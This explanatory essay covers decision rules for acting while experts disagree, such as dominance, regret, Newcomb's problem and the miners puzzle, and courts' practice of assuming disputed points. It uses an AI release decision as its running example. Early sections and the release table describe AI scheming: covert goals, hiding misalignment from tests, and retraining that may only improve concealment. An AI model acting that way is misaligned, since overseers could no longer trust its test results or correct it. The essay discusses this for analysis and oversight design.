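# AI oversight decisions that hold whichever side of a technical dispute is right

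## What it means for a decision to hold on either side

An AI company must decide whether to release a new model. The experts it consults disagree about whether the model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. More testing may narrow the disagreement, but the company cannot wait indefinitely. Regulators and courts face the same difficulty with other disputed facts, because they have to permit, forbid or give judgment by a certain date, whether or not the science is settled.

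One way to decide while a technical dispute is unresolved is to look for an action that is justified whichever side turns out to be right. The terms for this kind of reasoning come mostly from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly from law.

### States, regret and the sure-thing principle

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) divides a decision into acts, states and consequences. A state is one way the disputed facts may turn out, here "the model schemes" or "the model does not scheme", and each act has a consequence in each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl is best, because that gives a six-egg omelet with nothing extra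 to wash. If the egg is rotten, throwing it away is best. Using the saucer is best in neither state, because it always leaves a saucer to wash, but many sensible cooks would still choose it.

An action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. None of the cook's three options dominates another. Regret is how much worse an action does in a given state than the best action available in that state: a washed saucer if the egg was good, a whole omelet if a rotten egg went into the bowl. (Savage defined this quantity but called it "loss", finding "regret" too charged with emotion.)

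The choice is easy when one action does better in every possible state of the world. The reason is Savage's sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer one action to another on learning that a fact is true, and would also prefer it on learning that the fact is false, they can prefer it without knowing which. For example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the coming presidential election matters to the purchase. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of hardly any principle of decision that people accept so readily, but he added that it "all too seldom" settles a choice.

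Lawyers do something similar when they assume a point arguendo, which means treating a disputed point as true for the sake of argument to show that the conclusion does not depend on it. A judge who writes that a claim would fail even if the model did store the book has assumed the fact most favourable to the losing party and still reached the same verdict.

Disputes in AI oversight are often harder than the businessman's question, on which people can at least quote odds. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. In such conditions, RAND advises seeking policies that are robust over a wide range of plausible futures rather than the policy that is optimal for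 one best estimate.

A decision holds on either side if it is acceptable in every state under serious dispute. This standard is weaker than requiring the best action in each state, as the saucer example shows. It is also vaguer, because somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

### Two disputes

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. To say that a particular model is scheming is to make several claims, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of scheming research, separates: the model has goals that diverge from those of humans; it pursues them without instruction; it conceals them, knowing that humans want something else; and it knows that it is an AI system open to further training, and may try to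 influence that training. The paper also distinguishes the tendency to attempt these things (propensity) from the ability to do them (capability). Two experts who disagree about "scheming" may therefore be disagreeing about different claims. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, points out that a scheming system would by definition try to hide its misalignment. Testing therefore does not easily settle the dispute, because both sides would more or less expect a clean result. Summerfield and colleagues concluded that much of the research up to that point was not rigorous enough to support strong claims in either direction.

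The dispute over memorisation is as much about copyright as about machines. Memorisation is the storage, in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of training text that the model can reproduce nearly word for word. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe it as the model giving one particular sequence of words such a high probability that alternatives hardly ever appear. Researchers usually cannot locate the passage inside the model, so they infer memorisation from the text they extract. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that a model encodes information about its training data. But they deny that a successful extraction shows that the model holds a copy in the legal sense, because the result depends heavily on what the person extracting the text puts into the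 prompt. They observe that an encrypted file to which nobody has the key contains all the information in the original but is arguably not a copy of it.

Legal liability depends on which side is right. Lemley and Cooper explain that if the model contains a copy, creating the model or downloading it to another server is direct infringement, even if nobody ever asks it for the text, though fair use may still excuse the copying. If the model contains no copy, the legal risk shifts to particular outputs. More experiments alone would not settle the dispute, because part of it is about what "copy" should cover.

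### A release decision in numbers

Suppose the company with the suspect model can release it openly, release it in stages while monitoring what it does, or withhold it. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units, with withholding set at zero.

| Action | Model does not scheme | Model schemes | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | −900 | −900 | 900 |
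| Monitored, staged release | 90 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

No action dominates another. Open release beats monitored release by 10 if the model does not scheme, but does worse by 850 if it does. Both kinds of release beat withholding if the model does not scheme, and do worse than withholding if it does. The company therefore can't use the sure-thing principle to choose and needs another rule.

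A cautious board might choose the action with the least bad worst payoff, which is withholding. Savage thought this rule untenable and used the example of a ladder whose owner suspects a defect. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit either way, while using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and causes an injury worth a loss of 10 units if it is not. Someone who looks only at the worst payoff will throw the old ladder away even if tests indicate that it is sound. Likewise, as long as a test can miss a scheming model, any plan that allows release after a good result has a worst payoff below zero, so the board withholds whatever the result and might as well not have tested.

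Savage preferred to apply the same caution to regret, choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the model does not scheme, the best available payoff is 100, so the regrets are 0 for open release, 10 for monitored release and 100 for withholding. If it schemes, the best available payoff is 0, and the regrets are 900, 50 and 0. The largest regrets for the three actions are therefore 900, 50 and 100, so the rule selects monitored release. Savage also allowed drawing lots between actions, which would reduce the 50 to about 36, but a company would have trouble justifying a random choice to a regulator. He did not defend the rule for every case, but found it acceptable, roughly, when the regret it guarantees is small compared with the regret other serious options might bring. The 50 for monitored release is small compared with the 900 for open release, but less so compared with the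 100 for withholding.

Neither rule uses probabilities. The orthodox theory does: it recommends the action with the highest expected value, the sum of the payoffs with each multiplied by its probability. Write *p* for the probability that the model schemes. The expected values are then:

- open release: 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1000*p*
- monitored release: 90(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 90 − 140*p*
- withholding: 0

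Monitored release beats open release when 90 − 140*p* is greater than 100 − 1000*p*. That means 860*p* > 10, so *p* must exceed 1/86, or about 1.2%. It beats withholding when 90 − 140*p* is greater than zero, so *p* must be below 9/14, or about 64%. Between those bounds, it is the best of the three options. An executive who puts the risk of scheming at 2% and another who puts it at 50% should both choose monitored release, so they don't need to agree on the number.

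Even people whose probabilities fall outside the range have little reason to object. Savage, using the jury as his model, considered groups whose members share the same values and must act together but hold different probabilities. He suggested that they choose the action that keeps the largest loss, as judged by any member, as small as possible. Suppose one expert puts scheming at 1% and prefers open release, with an expected value of 90 against 88.6 for monitored release. Another puts it at 70% and prefers withholding, with 0 against −8 for monitored release. Neither would choose monitored release alone, but it falls short of their preferred options by only 1.4 and 8 units. The second expert would judge open release a loss of 600, and the first would judge withholding a loss of 90, so under Savage's rule they would choose monitored release. Savage called his suggestion "flagrantly undemocratic"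 because an opinion counts the same however many people hold it, and he noticed that members might misstate their probabilities to influence the result.

In practice, a decision that "holds on either side" is usually one that is best over a wide range of probabilities and close to best some way beyond it. Strict dominance is rare because safeguards nearly always make the outcome somewhat worse when they turn out to be unnecessary. If monitoring had no such drawback, monitored release would also score 100 when the model does not scheme. It would then dominate open release, but still not withholding.

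An action of this kind can also reduce the value of waiting for an answer. The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing instead of after. If the probability of scheming is 20%, a company that could learn the truth first would release the model openly if it was safe and withhold it otherwise, for an expected value of 80. Without that knowledge, a company that could only release openly or withhold would have to withhold and get 0, so the answer would be worth 80 units. If monitored release is also available, the company can expect 62 without the answer, which is then worth 18. The company would still benefit from knowing the answer, but it loses much less by acting before the dispute is resolved.

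### Four conditions

All of this arithmetic takes the table for granted, and a table can go wrong in ways that no calculation inside it will reveal.

The states in a decision table have to cover what may be true. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) argues that public policy on AI often fails this test, because policymakers do not know all the possible outcomes, all their options or even where the problem begins and ends. Savage's partial remedy was to split the states. A cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet should list each state of the egg twice, once with each answer. The release table needs the same split if anyone doubts the monitoring. Suppose monitoring misses one scheming model in ten, and a miss brings the full loss of 900. The expected payoff of monitored release when the model schemes drops from −50 to −135, and the upper bound on *p* falls from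 64% to 40%. The effect on the regret rule is greater because the rule takes no account of how unlikely a miss is. Monitored release now has a largest regret of 900, so the rule selects withholding. Splitting does not resolve Nordström's worry, because it helps only with possibilities that somebody has thought of.

The choice of action must also not affect the state. This condition is called act-state independence, and the sure-thing principle fails without it. The standard counterexample is a businessman whose purchase would help one of the candidates to win. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, writes the condition as P(*B* | do(*f*)) = P(*B* | do(*g*)), which means that the event *B* must be equally probable whether one does *f* or *g*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires acts and states to be probabilistically independent, but Pearl considers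 that too strict and rules out only causal influence. For example, careful developers may be both more likely to monitor their models and less likely to have trained a schemer, and on Pearl's account that correlation doesn't violate the condition. Retraining the model against signs of scheming, however, might remove the hidden aim or merely improve its concealment, and in either case the company could no longer treat *p* as the same number in every row.

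Both sides have to mean the same action. Savage defines an act as a list of consequences, one for each state, and a whole plan can count as a single act. For example, "release in stages, and withdraw the model at the first sign of concealment" is one row of the table. "Monitored release" alone is too vague to be a row, because it could describe a weekly look at a sample of logs or a team with the power to shut the model down within the hour. An expert who thinks the model harmless may have agreed to the sample, and an expert who fears it may have agreed to the team. The 90 would then belong to one arrangement and the −50 to the other, and no available action would have both numbers. People can support an action for different reasons, provided that it is the same action.

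It also matters how much value the action loses if the feared state is false. In the table, monitored release loses 10 units and withholding loses 100, so withholding is hard to defend to anyone who doubts that the model schemes, even though it looks safe in both columns. The same question arises over memorisation. A developer that strips every copyrighted book from its training data can answer the claim that its model stores those books, but it loses the use of them even if the courts decide that models store no copies. Whether a loss is acceptable depends partly on who bears it, since some of it falls on users who go without a useful model and seldom have a say in the decision. It also depends on how many dangers the company is guarding against. Ten safeguards that lose 10 units each would use up the whole value of the release, even if all ten dangers turned out to be imaginary.

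## Puzzles in which reasoning state by state goes wrong

Dominance and the sure-thing principle both compare actions one state at a time. Philosophers and statisticians have devised puzzles in which this method leads to a bad choice, or seems to.

### Disarmament

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, uses nuclear disarmament as the example in a section headed "Dominance, and a Fallacy". A nation must choose whether to have nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow its lead. War would be less terrible without them, and peace would be better too, since there could be no nuclear accidents. Disarming looks better in both states, so the nation should apparently disarm.

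In a textbook chapter on decision theory, Michael Titelbaum assigns numbers to the example, using chances of war that a believer in deterrence might accept.

| Action | War | Peace | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% |

Disarming does better by 50 units in each column. But its expected value is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30, while that of arming is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10. The column-by-column comparison leaves out the main effect of disarming, which on these figures is to raise the probability of war from 0.1 to 0.8. Titelbaum also mentions a student who makes the same mistake, deciding not to study for an exam because the effort would be wasted whether the student is going to pass or fail.

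The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes Jeffrey's diagnosis that the argument needs act-state independence as an extra premise, which deterrence would violate. An advocate of disarmament can try to defend the premise, for example by conceding that nuclear weapons deter deliberate attacks but arguing that they make accidental war more likely by about the same amount. The dominance argument would then work, but most of its persuasive force would come from a claim about the causes of war.

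The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. In Titelbaum's table, war is 100 units worse than peace whichever action the nation takes, and disarming is 50 units better than arming in either state. Disarming is therefore the better choice as long as it raises the chance of war by less than 50 percentage points. The believer in deterrence puts the rise at 70 points. Someone who put it at 30 would agree that arming deters war and still favour disarming.

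### Newcomb's problem

If deterrence works, arming causes peace. An action can also be correlated with a state without influencing it, and decision theorists disagree about whether dominance applies in such cases. Their standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives a version with definite odds. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if they expected you to take that box alone.

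The case for taking both boxes is a dominance argument. The million is already there or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever they saw. The case for taking only the opaque box rests on expected value. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and people who take both can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

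The second calculation follows Jeffrey's rule, which philosophers call evidential decision theory and which weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given* the act. Its followers may use dominance only when the act is no evidence about the state, and here it is strong evidence. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle made this objection to the dominance argument.

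Causal decision theorists use dominance whenever the act does not influence the state, even if the two are correlated. Robert Stalnaker's 1972 *Letter to David Lewis* proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that it *would* come about if one performed the act. Choosing one box to get good news about its contents changes the evidence but not the facts, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason. He accepted the odd consequence that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there, but has no reason to wish they had chosen differently, since another choice would have changed only the fair odds.

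According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the original rule sometimes picks the wrong act, and he tried to repair it. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey questioned whether the problem is a decision at all. Suppose you are told that the predictor foresees 90% of one-box choices and 90% of two-box choices, and also that 90% of the people predicted to take one box do so. Those figures are consistent only if the probability that you will take one box is exactly 50%. In a real decision, that probability should be able to change as you deliberate.

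The dispute remains open. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The more useful part of Schmidtz and Wright's essay for practical decisions concerns people who don't know whether their act influences the state. They discuss the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene might cause both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer. If the states are "I will get cancer" and "I will not", smoking appears to dominate for anyone who enjoys it. But this reasoning is sound only if smoking doesn't cause cancer, which is the point in dispute. Schmidtz and Wright would make the states "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer". A decision to smoke can't change which of those is true, and smoking no longer dominates, because it is much worse than not smoking if it does cause cancer.

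We can redraw the disarmament table in the same way, with the states "nuclear weapons deter war" and "they make no difference to the chance of war". If they deter war to the extent assumed in Titelbaum's figures, arming is better by 20 units. If they make no difference, disarming is better by 50. Disarming therefore has the higher expected value if the probability that deterrence works is below 5/7, or about 71%. Neither option is now better in both states, and the two camps can see that they disagree about deterrence.

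### The miners

Floodwater threatens ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns. The puzzle goes back to the philosophers Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) started much of the recent debate about it. The table gives the number of miners saved.

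| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it. Otherwise they should block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save all ten.

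The puzzle arises when the rescuers argue by cases. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so we ought to block A or we ought to block B. Pruss (2011), in *The Miner Puzzle*, lists those three premises together with the denials of "we ought to block A" and "we ought to block B". All five statements seem true, but they are inconsistent if modus ponens holds, the rule that "Q" follows from "if P, then Q" and "P".

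This puzzle doesn't refute the sure-thing principle, which applies only when the same action is preferred in both states. Blocking A is better than blocking neither only if the miners are in A, and blocking B is better only if they are in B. Each state therefore has an action better than blocking neither, but no single action is better in both. The plan "block whichever shaft the miners are in" would be better in both, but the rescuers can't carry it out without learning where the miners are.

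The same mistake can arise in a committee. Suppose one engineer is certain the miners are in A and another is certain they are in B. Both will vote to block a shaft rather than leave both open. Their agreement is very little help to the person holding the sandbags, because they disagree about which shaft to block. Each thinks that one miner would die if both shafts were left open, and that ten would die under the other's plan.

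Philosophers and linguists agree that the rescuers should block neither shaft, but disagree about which step of the argument fails. One suggestion is that "ought" is ambiguous, meaning what is best given the facts in the conditionals and what is best given the evidence in the conclusion. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject this, along with proposals to deny a premise or find a hidden logical form. The ambiguity view has trouble with advice. If someone phones to say that the miners are in A, the caller seems to be answering the question the rescuers were asking, not one about another kind of "ought".

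Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens is invalid. According to *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026), they think that what somebody ought to do is always relative to a body of information. Roughly, "if the miners are in A" adds the miners' location to that information, so "we ought to block A" is true under the supposition. Without the supposition, it is false, even if the miners really are in A. They argue that most everyday uses of modus ponens are still safe.

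Malte Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that the puzzle can be solved without giving up the rule. One way is to count an argument as valid if anyone who has accepted the premises as information must also accept the conclusion. Rescuers who have accepted that the miners are in A ought to block A, but rescuers who know only "A or B" have neither location to act on. On this view, the mistake is arguing by cases. Martin Aher reaches a similar practical result with another theory of meaning, on which we ought to block a shaft only if we know where the miners are.

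For someone making a decision, the choice between these theories matters less than the point they share, which is that a recommendation made under a supposition may depend on knowing that the supposition is true. "If the model is dangerous, withhold it; if it is safe, release it" is good advice to a company that is about to find out which it is. If the company is not about to find out, that advice alone gives it no reason to reject a third option.

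### A bet that reverses

Jeffrey's nation overlooked an effect of its own action. In 1972 the mathematician Colin Blyth used Simpson's paradox to produce a similar failure in a seemingly harmless bet. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here is an example using invented medical records.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
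|---|---|---|
| Men | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Women | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Among men, and also among women, patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't. Among all patients, those who took the drug recovered more often, because most of them were men, and men recovered more often whether they took it or not.

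Blyth's game offers two bets on such records. In the first, you draw records at random until you reach a patient who took the drug, and you win a dollar if that patient recovered. The second is the same, except that you draw until you reach a patient who did not take the drug. If you knew the patient would be a man, you would prefer the second bet, because it would give you an 80% chance of winning and the first only 70%. You would also prefer it if you knew the patient would be a woman, since the chances would be 30% and 20%. By the sure-thing principle, you should then prefer the second bet even without knowing the patient's sex. But the first bet wins 60% of the time and the second only 40%.

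Blyth concluded that the principle does not apply to choices involving sequential operations, such as repeated draws. Pearl instead argues that the game violates his causal condition, because the choice of bet changes the probability of the state. Choosing the first bet gives you an 80% chance of betting on a man, and choosing the second gives you a 20% chance.

A small change to the game supports Pearl's diagnosis. Suppose you first toss a coin to decide whether to bet on a man or a woman, and then draw until you reach a patient of that sex who took the drug, or one who did not, depending on your bet. The game is still sequential, but your choice of bet no longer affects the patient's sex. The first bet now wins 45% of the time and the second 55%, as the sure-thing principle predicts.

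Each bet's overall chance of winning is the average of its chances for men and women, weighted by how likely the bet is to be on a man or a woman. If both bets have the same chance *w* of being on a man, the second bet's advantage is 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 percentage points, whatever *w* is. The first bet can have the better overall chance only if the weights differ between the bets.

Now suppose a doctor has the same records and must decide whether to give the drug to a patient whose sex is not on record. Assume that sex is the only relevant difference between the people who took the drug and those who did not. Prescribing the drug will not change the patient's sex, so the doctor should follow the separate figures for men and women and withhold it. The gambler should follow the totals and make the opposite choice, because the gambler's act, unlike the doctor's, selects the patient.

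Whether Blyth's game is a counterexample depends partly on how the principle is worded. Blyth told Pearl in 2015 that Savage had been concerned at first but later denied that it was one. Pearl considers it a counterexample to the principle as Savage worded it, but not to the version with the causal condition. The essay *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* calls the alleged counterexamples spurious. Dong, Cai and Zhao also disagree with Pearl about the paradox itself. In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, they argue that some reversals do not come from confounding, meaning a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Their objection doesn't affect the repaired principle, which needs only the equal weights.

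Pearl adds a case in which an action seems to help every group but helps nobody. Suppose that three people classed as healthy have 20, 20 and 11 years to live, and two classed as ill have 5 years each. The averages are 17 and 5. A better test then reveals that the person with 11 years is ill. The averages rise to 20 and 7, although nobody will live longer. Doctors call this stage migration. Anyone who judged the test by comparing each group's average before and after would wrongly conclude that it saves lives.

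### What remains usable

Jeffrey's and Blyth's examples show that a dominance argument fails when the choice of action changes the probabilities of the states enough to outweigh the action's advantage within each state. Otherwise the argument holds, and Newcomb's problem leaves open only whether a correlation counts as such a change when the action doesn't influence the state. The miners puzzle shows that even if some action is better in each state, it doesn't follow that some action is better overall. The puzzle is no objection to choosing a single action that does tolerably well in both states.

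That weaker standard only partly avoids Jeffrey's objection. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners wherever they are, so the result can't be worse than nine, however the probabilities change. Low regret is no such guarantee, because regret is measured by comparing actions within one state at a time. Disarming has zero regret in both war and peace, yet it is still the wrong choice on the deterrence advocate's figures.

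## How appellate courts decide without settling the disputed point

An appellate court, which reviews the decisions of lower courts, can often decide a case without resolving every point the parties dispute. It does this by assuming a disputed point arguendo (for the sake of argument) in favour of the party who is going to lose, then showing that this party loses anyway. The court leaves the point open, so later courts remain free to decide it either way.

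Suppose a publisher sues an AI developer and can win only if the developer's model contains a copy of a book and fair use does not excuse the copying. The parties disagree about whether the model contains a copy. A judge who concludes that fair use would excuse the copying can assume there is a copy and still rule for the developer. A federal judge did much the same over the training of models in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). The judge doesn't have to consider the other possibility, because the publisher would also lose if there were no copy.

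The judge needs to test only the assumption that the model contains a copy, because that fact can help only the publisher. A ruling for the developer would prove much less if the judge assumed that the model contained no copy, because the publisher could fairly object that the ruling assumed the point in dispute.

A regulator can use the courts' method by assuming the facts least favourable to the action it proposes. It should assume that the model does not scheme if it wants to forbid a release, and that the model does scheme if it wants to permit one. If the action is still justified, the regulator can take it without waiting for the experts to agree.

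Deciding what counts as "justified" is harder for regulators than for judges, because the law sets what the publisher has to prove, while an agency often has to choose its own standard. In the earlier release example, monitored release did 50 units worse than withholding if the model schemed. That release fails if the agency permits only releases that are at least as good as withholding, and passes if the agency tolerates losses of up to 60 units. Either standard is defensible, but an agency that picks one after seeing the numbers has shown very little about whether the release is justified.

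The agency also needs to know which assumption is unfavourable. This is unclear if it proposes ordering a suspect model retrained, because retraining might teach a scheming model to hide better and might make a harmless one less useful. The agency would then have to check whether the order is justified under each assumption.

### Skipping the lawyer's mistakes

A Florida defendant named Washington pleaded guilty to three murders, and a judge sentenced him to death. He later argued that his lawyer had failed him at sentencing, in particular by not seeking character witnesses or a psychiatric report. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who makes such a claim must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without those errors. Lawyers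 call the second requirement prejudice.

The claim requires both an error by the lawyer and prejudice to the defendant, so a court can reject it for lack of prejudice without deciding whether the lawyer erred. The justices told lower courts to do this whenever it was easier, which they expected would be often. They wrote that the purpose of such a claim is "not to grade counsel's performance", and they worried that too much scrutiny would burden defence lawyers and harm the whole criminal justice system.

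Washington offered 14 affidavits from friends, neighbours and relatives, and two reports that described him as depressed about money but not extremely disturbed. The sentencing judge had found several aggravating circumstances in each murder. In the Supreme Court's view, the new evidence would barely have changed the case before the judge, and it might have hurt Washington because his criminal record would probably have been admitted too. The Court therefore ruled against him "even assuming" that his lawyer had acted unreasonably.

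However, the Court also decided that the lawyer had acted reasonably, and called the result a "double failure". A smaller dispute in the same case is a better example. Florida had called the sentencing judge to testify at a later hearing, over Washington's objection. The Supreme Court reached its conclusion without relying on the testimony, so it did not need to decide whether such testimony was generally admissible.

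The shortcut works only if a court can judge prejudice without first judging the lawyer. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the two-part test, pointed out that some lawyers perform so badly that the defendant need not show prejudice, and cited a ruling that a sleeping lawyer is equivalent to no lawyer. A court can't skip the lawyer's conduct in such a case, because the conduct determines whether prejudice has to be shown. Lesser failings can also make prejudice hard to judge, a problem Justice Marshall raised in dissent. If a lawyer never looked for witnesses, the record won't contain what they would have said, and a court may see no prejudice because the lawyer did so little.

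Appellate courts use a similar method, called harmless-error review, when a trial judge may have made a legal mistake, such as letting the jury hear a confession it should not have heard. The appellate court can assume the judge was wrong and ask whether the mistake mattered. If it did not, the court upholds the conviction without deciding whether the judge was wrong.

The two doctrines differ in who has to remove the remaining doubt. Under *Strickland*, the defendant must show a reasonable probability of a different result. For most constitutional errors at trial, *Chapman v. California* (1967) requires the prosecution to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. If a court saw a small but real chance that the jury would otherwise have acquitted, the defendant might well lose under the first rule and win under the second. A regulator that assumes a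 model schemes faces the same choice. It can require the developer to show that the safeguards would still work, or permit the release unless somebody shows that they would not.

### The court's own power

By the mid-1990s, according to *The Demise of Hypothetical Jurisdiction in the Federal Courts*, every federal court of appeals had extended the method to its own jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to hear a case. If that power was doubtful but the claim was plainly bad, the court assumed it had the power and rejected the claim. Courts used this practice, known as hypothetical jurisdiction, when the merits (the substance of the case) were easier to decide than jurisdiction and the same party would win on either ground.

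In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the practice. An environmental group had sued a small Chicago manufacturer that had failed for years to file forms about its hazardous chemicals. The company filed the overdue forms after the group gave notice but before the group sued. The case raised the questions of whether the statute allowed citizens to sue over violations that were entirely in the past, and whether the group had standing, which requires an injury that the court's remedy would redress. The penalties would have gone to the U.S. Treasury, not to the group.

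All nine justices agreed that the suit had to fail, but they disagreed about which question to decide first. Justice Stevens wanted to start with the statute, which he read as not allowing such suits. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that the Court had to start with standing. He found none, so the Court did not decide what the statute allowed. He reasoned that jurisdiction is the power to declare the law, and that a court without it can only say so and dismiss the case. A court that assumes its jurisdiction produces "nothing more than a hypothetical judgment", which he compared to an advisory opinion, a statement of the law outside any real case that American federal courts may not give.

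Justice Breyer agreed that the group lacked standing, but not that courts must always settle jurisdiction first. He questioned why judges should puzzle over an intractable jurisdictional question when "the same party would win or lose regardless". The time they spend on it delays other people's cases. He noted that the number of appeals filed per appellate judgeship rose from 132 in 1971 to 311 in 1996.

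Breyer's question is a good one if only the two parties matter, but even they may care why the company wins. After a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, a plaintiff can usually sue again in a court that has it, but a plaintiff who loses on the merits usually cannot. A ruling on the statute could also have stopped similar suits by groups not involved in this case. The two kinds of win have different consequences, so it would be wrong to enter them as the same outcome in a decision table.

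Under Scalia's argument, a court can't assume its own jurisdiction in order to rule on the merits, because it has no power to rule on them if the assumption is false. It can still assume that a lawyer erred, though, because it has the power to reject the claim whether or not the lawyer did. Similarly, an agency can assume that a model is dangerous in order to test a proposed order, but it can't assume that the law allows it to issue the order.

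The ban may be less strict than it sounds. Scalia conceded that some earlier decisions had "diluted the absolute purity" of the rule. O'Connor and Kennedy, two of the five justices in the majority, added that they did not consider the opinion's list of exceptions complete. Steinman, in *After Steel Co*, emphasises these reservations and says that even the majority accepted that courts may assume jurisdiction in exceptional circumstances. But Kulp (2021), in *Jurisdictional Avoidance*, reads the ban as absolute and thinks that lower courts have misread the older cases to carry on as before.

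Many federal appeals courts continued to assume jurisdiction without deciding whether they had it, by distinguishing the limits that the Constitution places on their jurisdiction from those that Congress sets by statute. The federal appeals court in New York still does this when the doubt is only about a statute and the claim fails on more obvious grounds. In June 2023, the Supreme Court declined to review that practice in *Waleski v. Montgomery, McCracken, Walker & Rhoads, LLP*. Justice Thomas (2023) dissented, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. He considered the distinction untenable because lower federal courts have only the jurisdiction that Congress gives them, so a court that exceeds a statutory limit also acts without power. He also noted that the appeals courts had long been divided on the matter.

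Some academics still defend the practice. In *The Case for Hypothetical Jurisdiction*, Badalamenti (2025) argues that federal courts should sometimes be allowed to assume, for the sake of argument, that they have jurisdiction.

### Questions that stay open

Leaving a point open may do the parties no harm and still harm everyone who later needs the answer. The best evidence comes from qualified immunity, an American doctrine that protects government officials from paying damages for violating someone's constitutional rights unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. A court can ask whether the official violated a right and whether that right was clearly established. If the right was not clearly established, the official wins whether or not there was a violation.

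That makes the first question easy to skip. But a right usually becomes clearly established through an earlier ruling by the Supreme Court or the regional appeals court. If a court skips the first question because no earlier ruling exists, it adds no ruling for the next plaintiff to cite, and the next official can win for the same reason. A safety law that required precautions only against "established" dangers could work the same way. If an agency cleared each model without deciding whether a danger was real, the next developer could still say that nobody had established it.

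In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court tried to stop courts from leaving constitutional questions unsettled by requiring them to decide those questions before ruling on an official's immunity. Judges complained about the extra work and about rulings that nobody could appeal. Hughes's *Not a Failed Experiment* describes a case in which an appeals court held that the supper prayer at a state military college was unconstitutional but gave the officials immunity. The officials wanted to keep the prayer and asked the Supreme Court to review the case, which they had technically won, but the Court refused.

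In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court made the order optional but called it "often beneficial". One of the Court's reasons, according to Nahmod Law (2009), was the general principle that courts should avoid unnecessary constitutional rulings. The justices did not say when a court should skip the question.

Hughes had already used published decisions from three years to measure how often appeals courts dismissed a claim on immunity grounds and left the constitutional question undecided. The table shows the results.

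| Year | Constitutional question first? | Claims | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | No rule | 111 | 38 (34%) |
| 1995 | Preferred | 151 | 39 (26%) |
| 2005 | Required | 166 | 2 (1%) |

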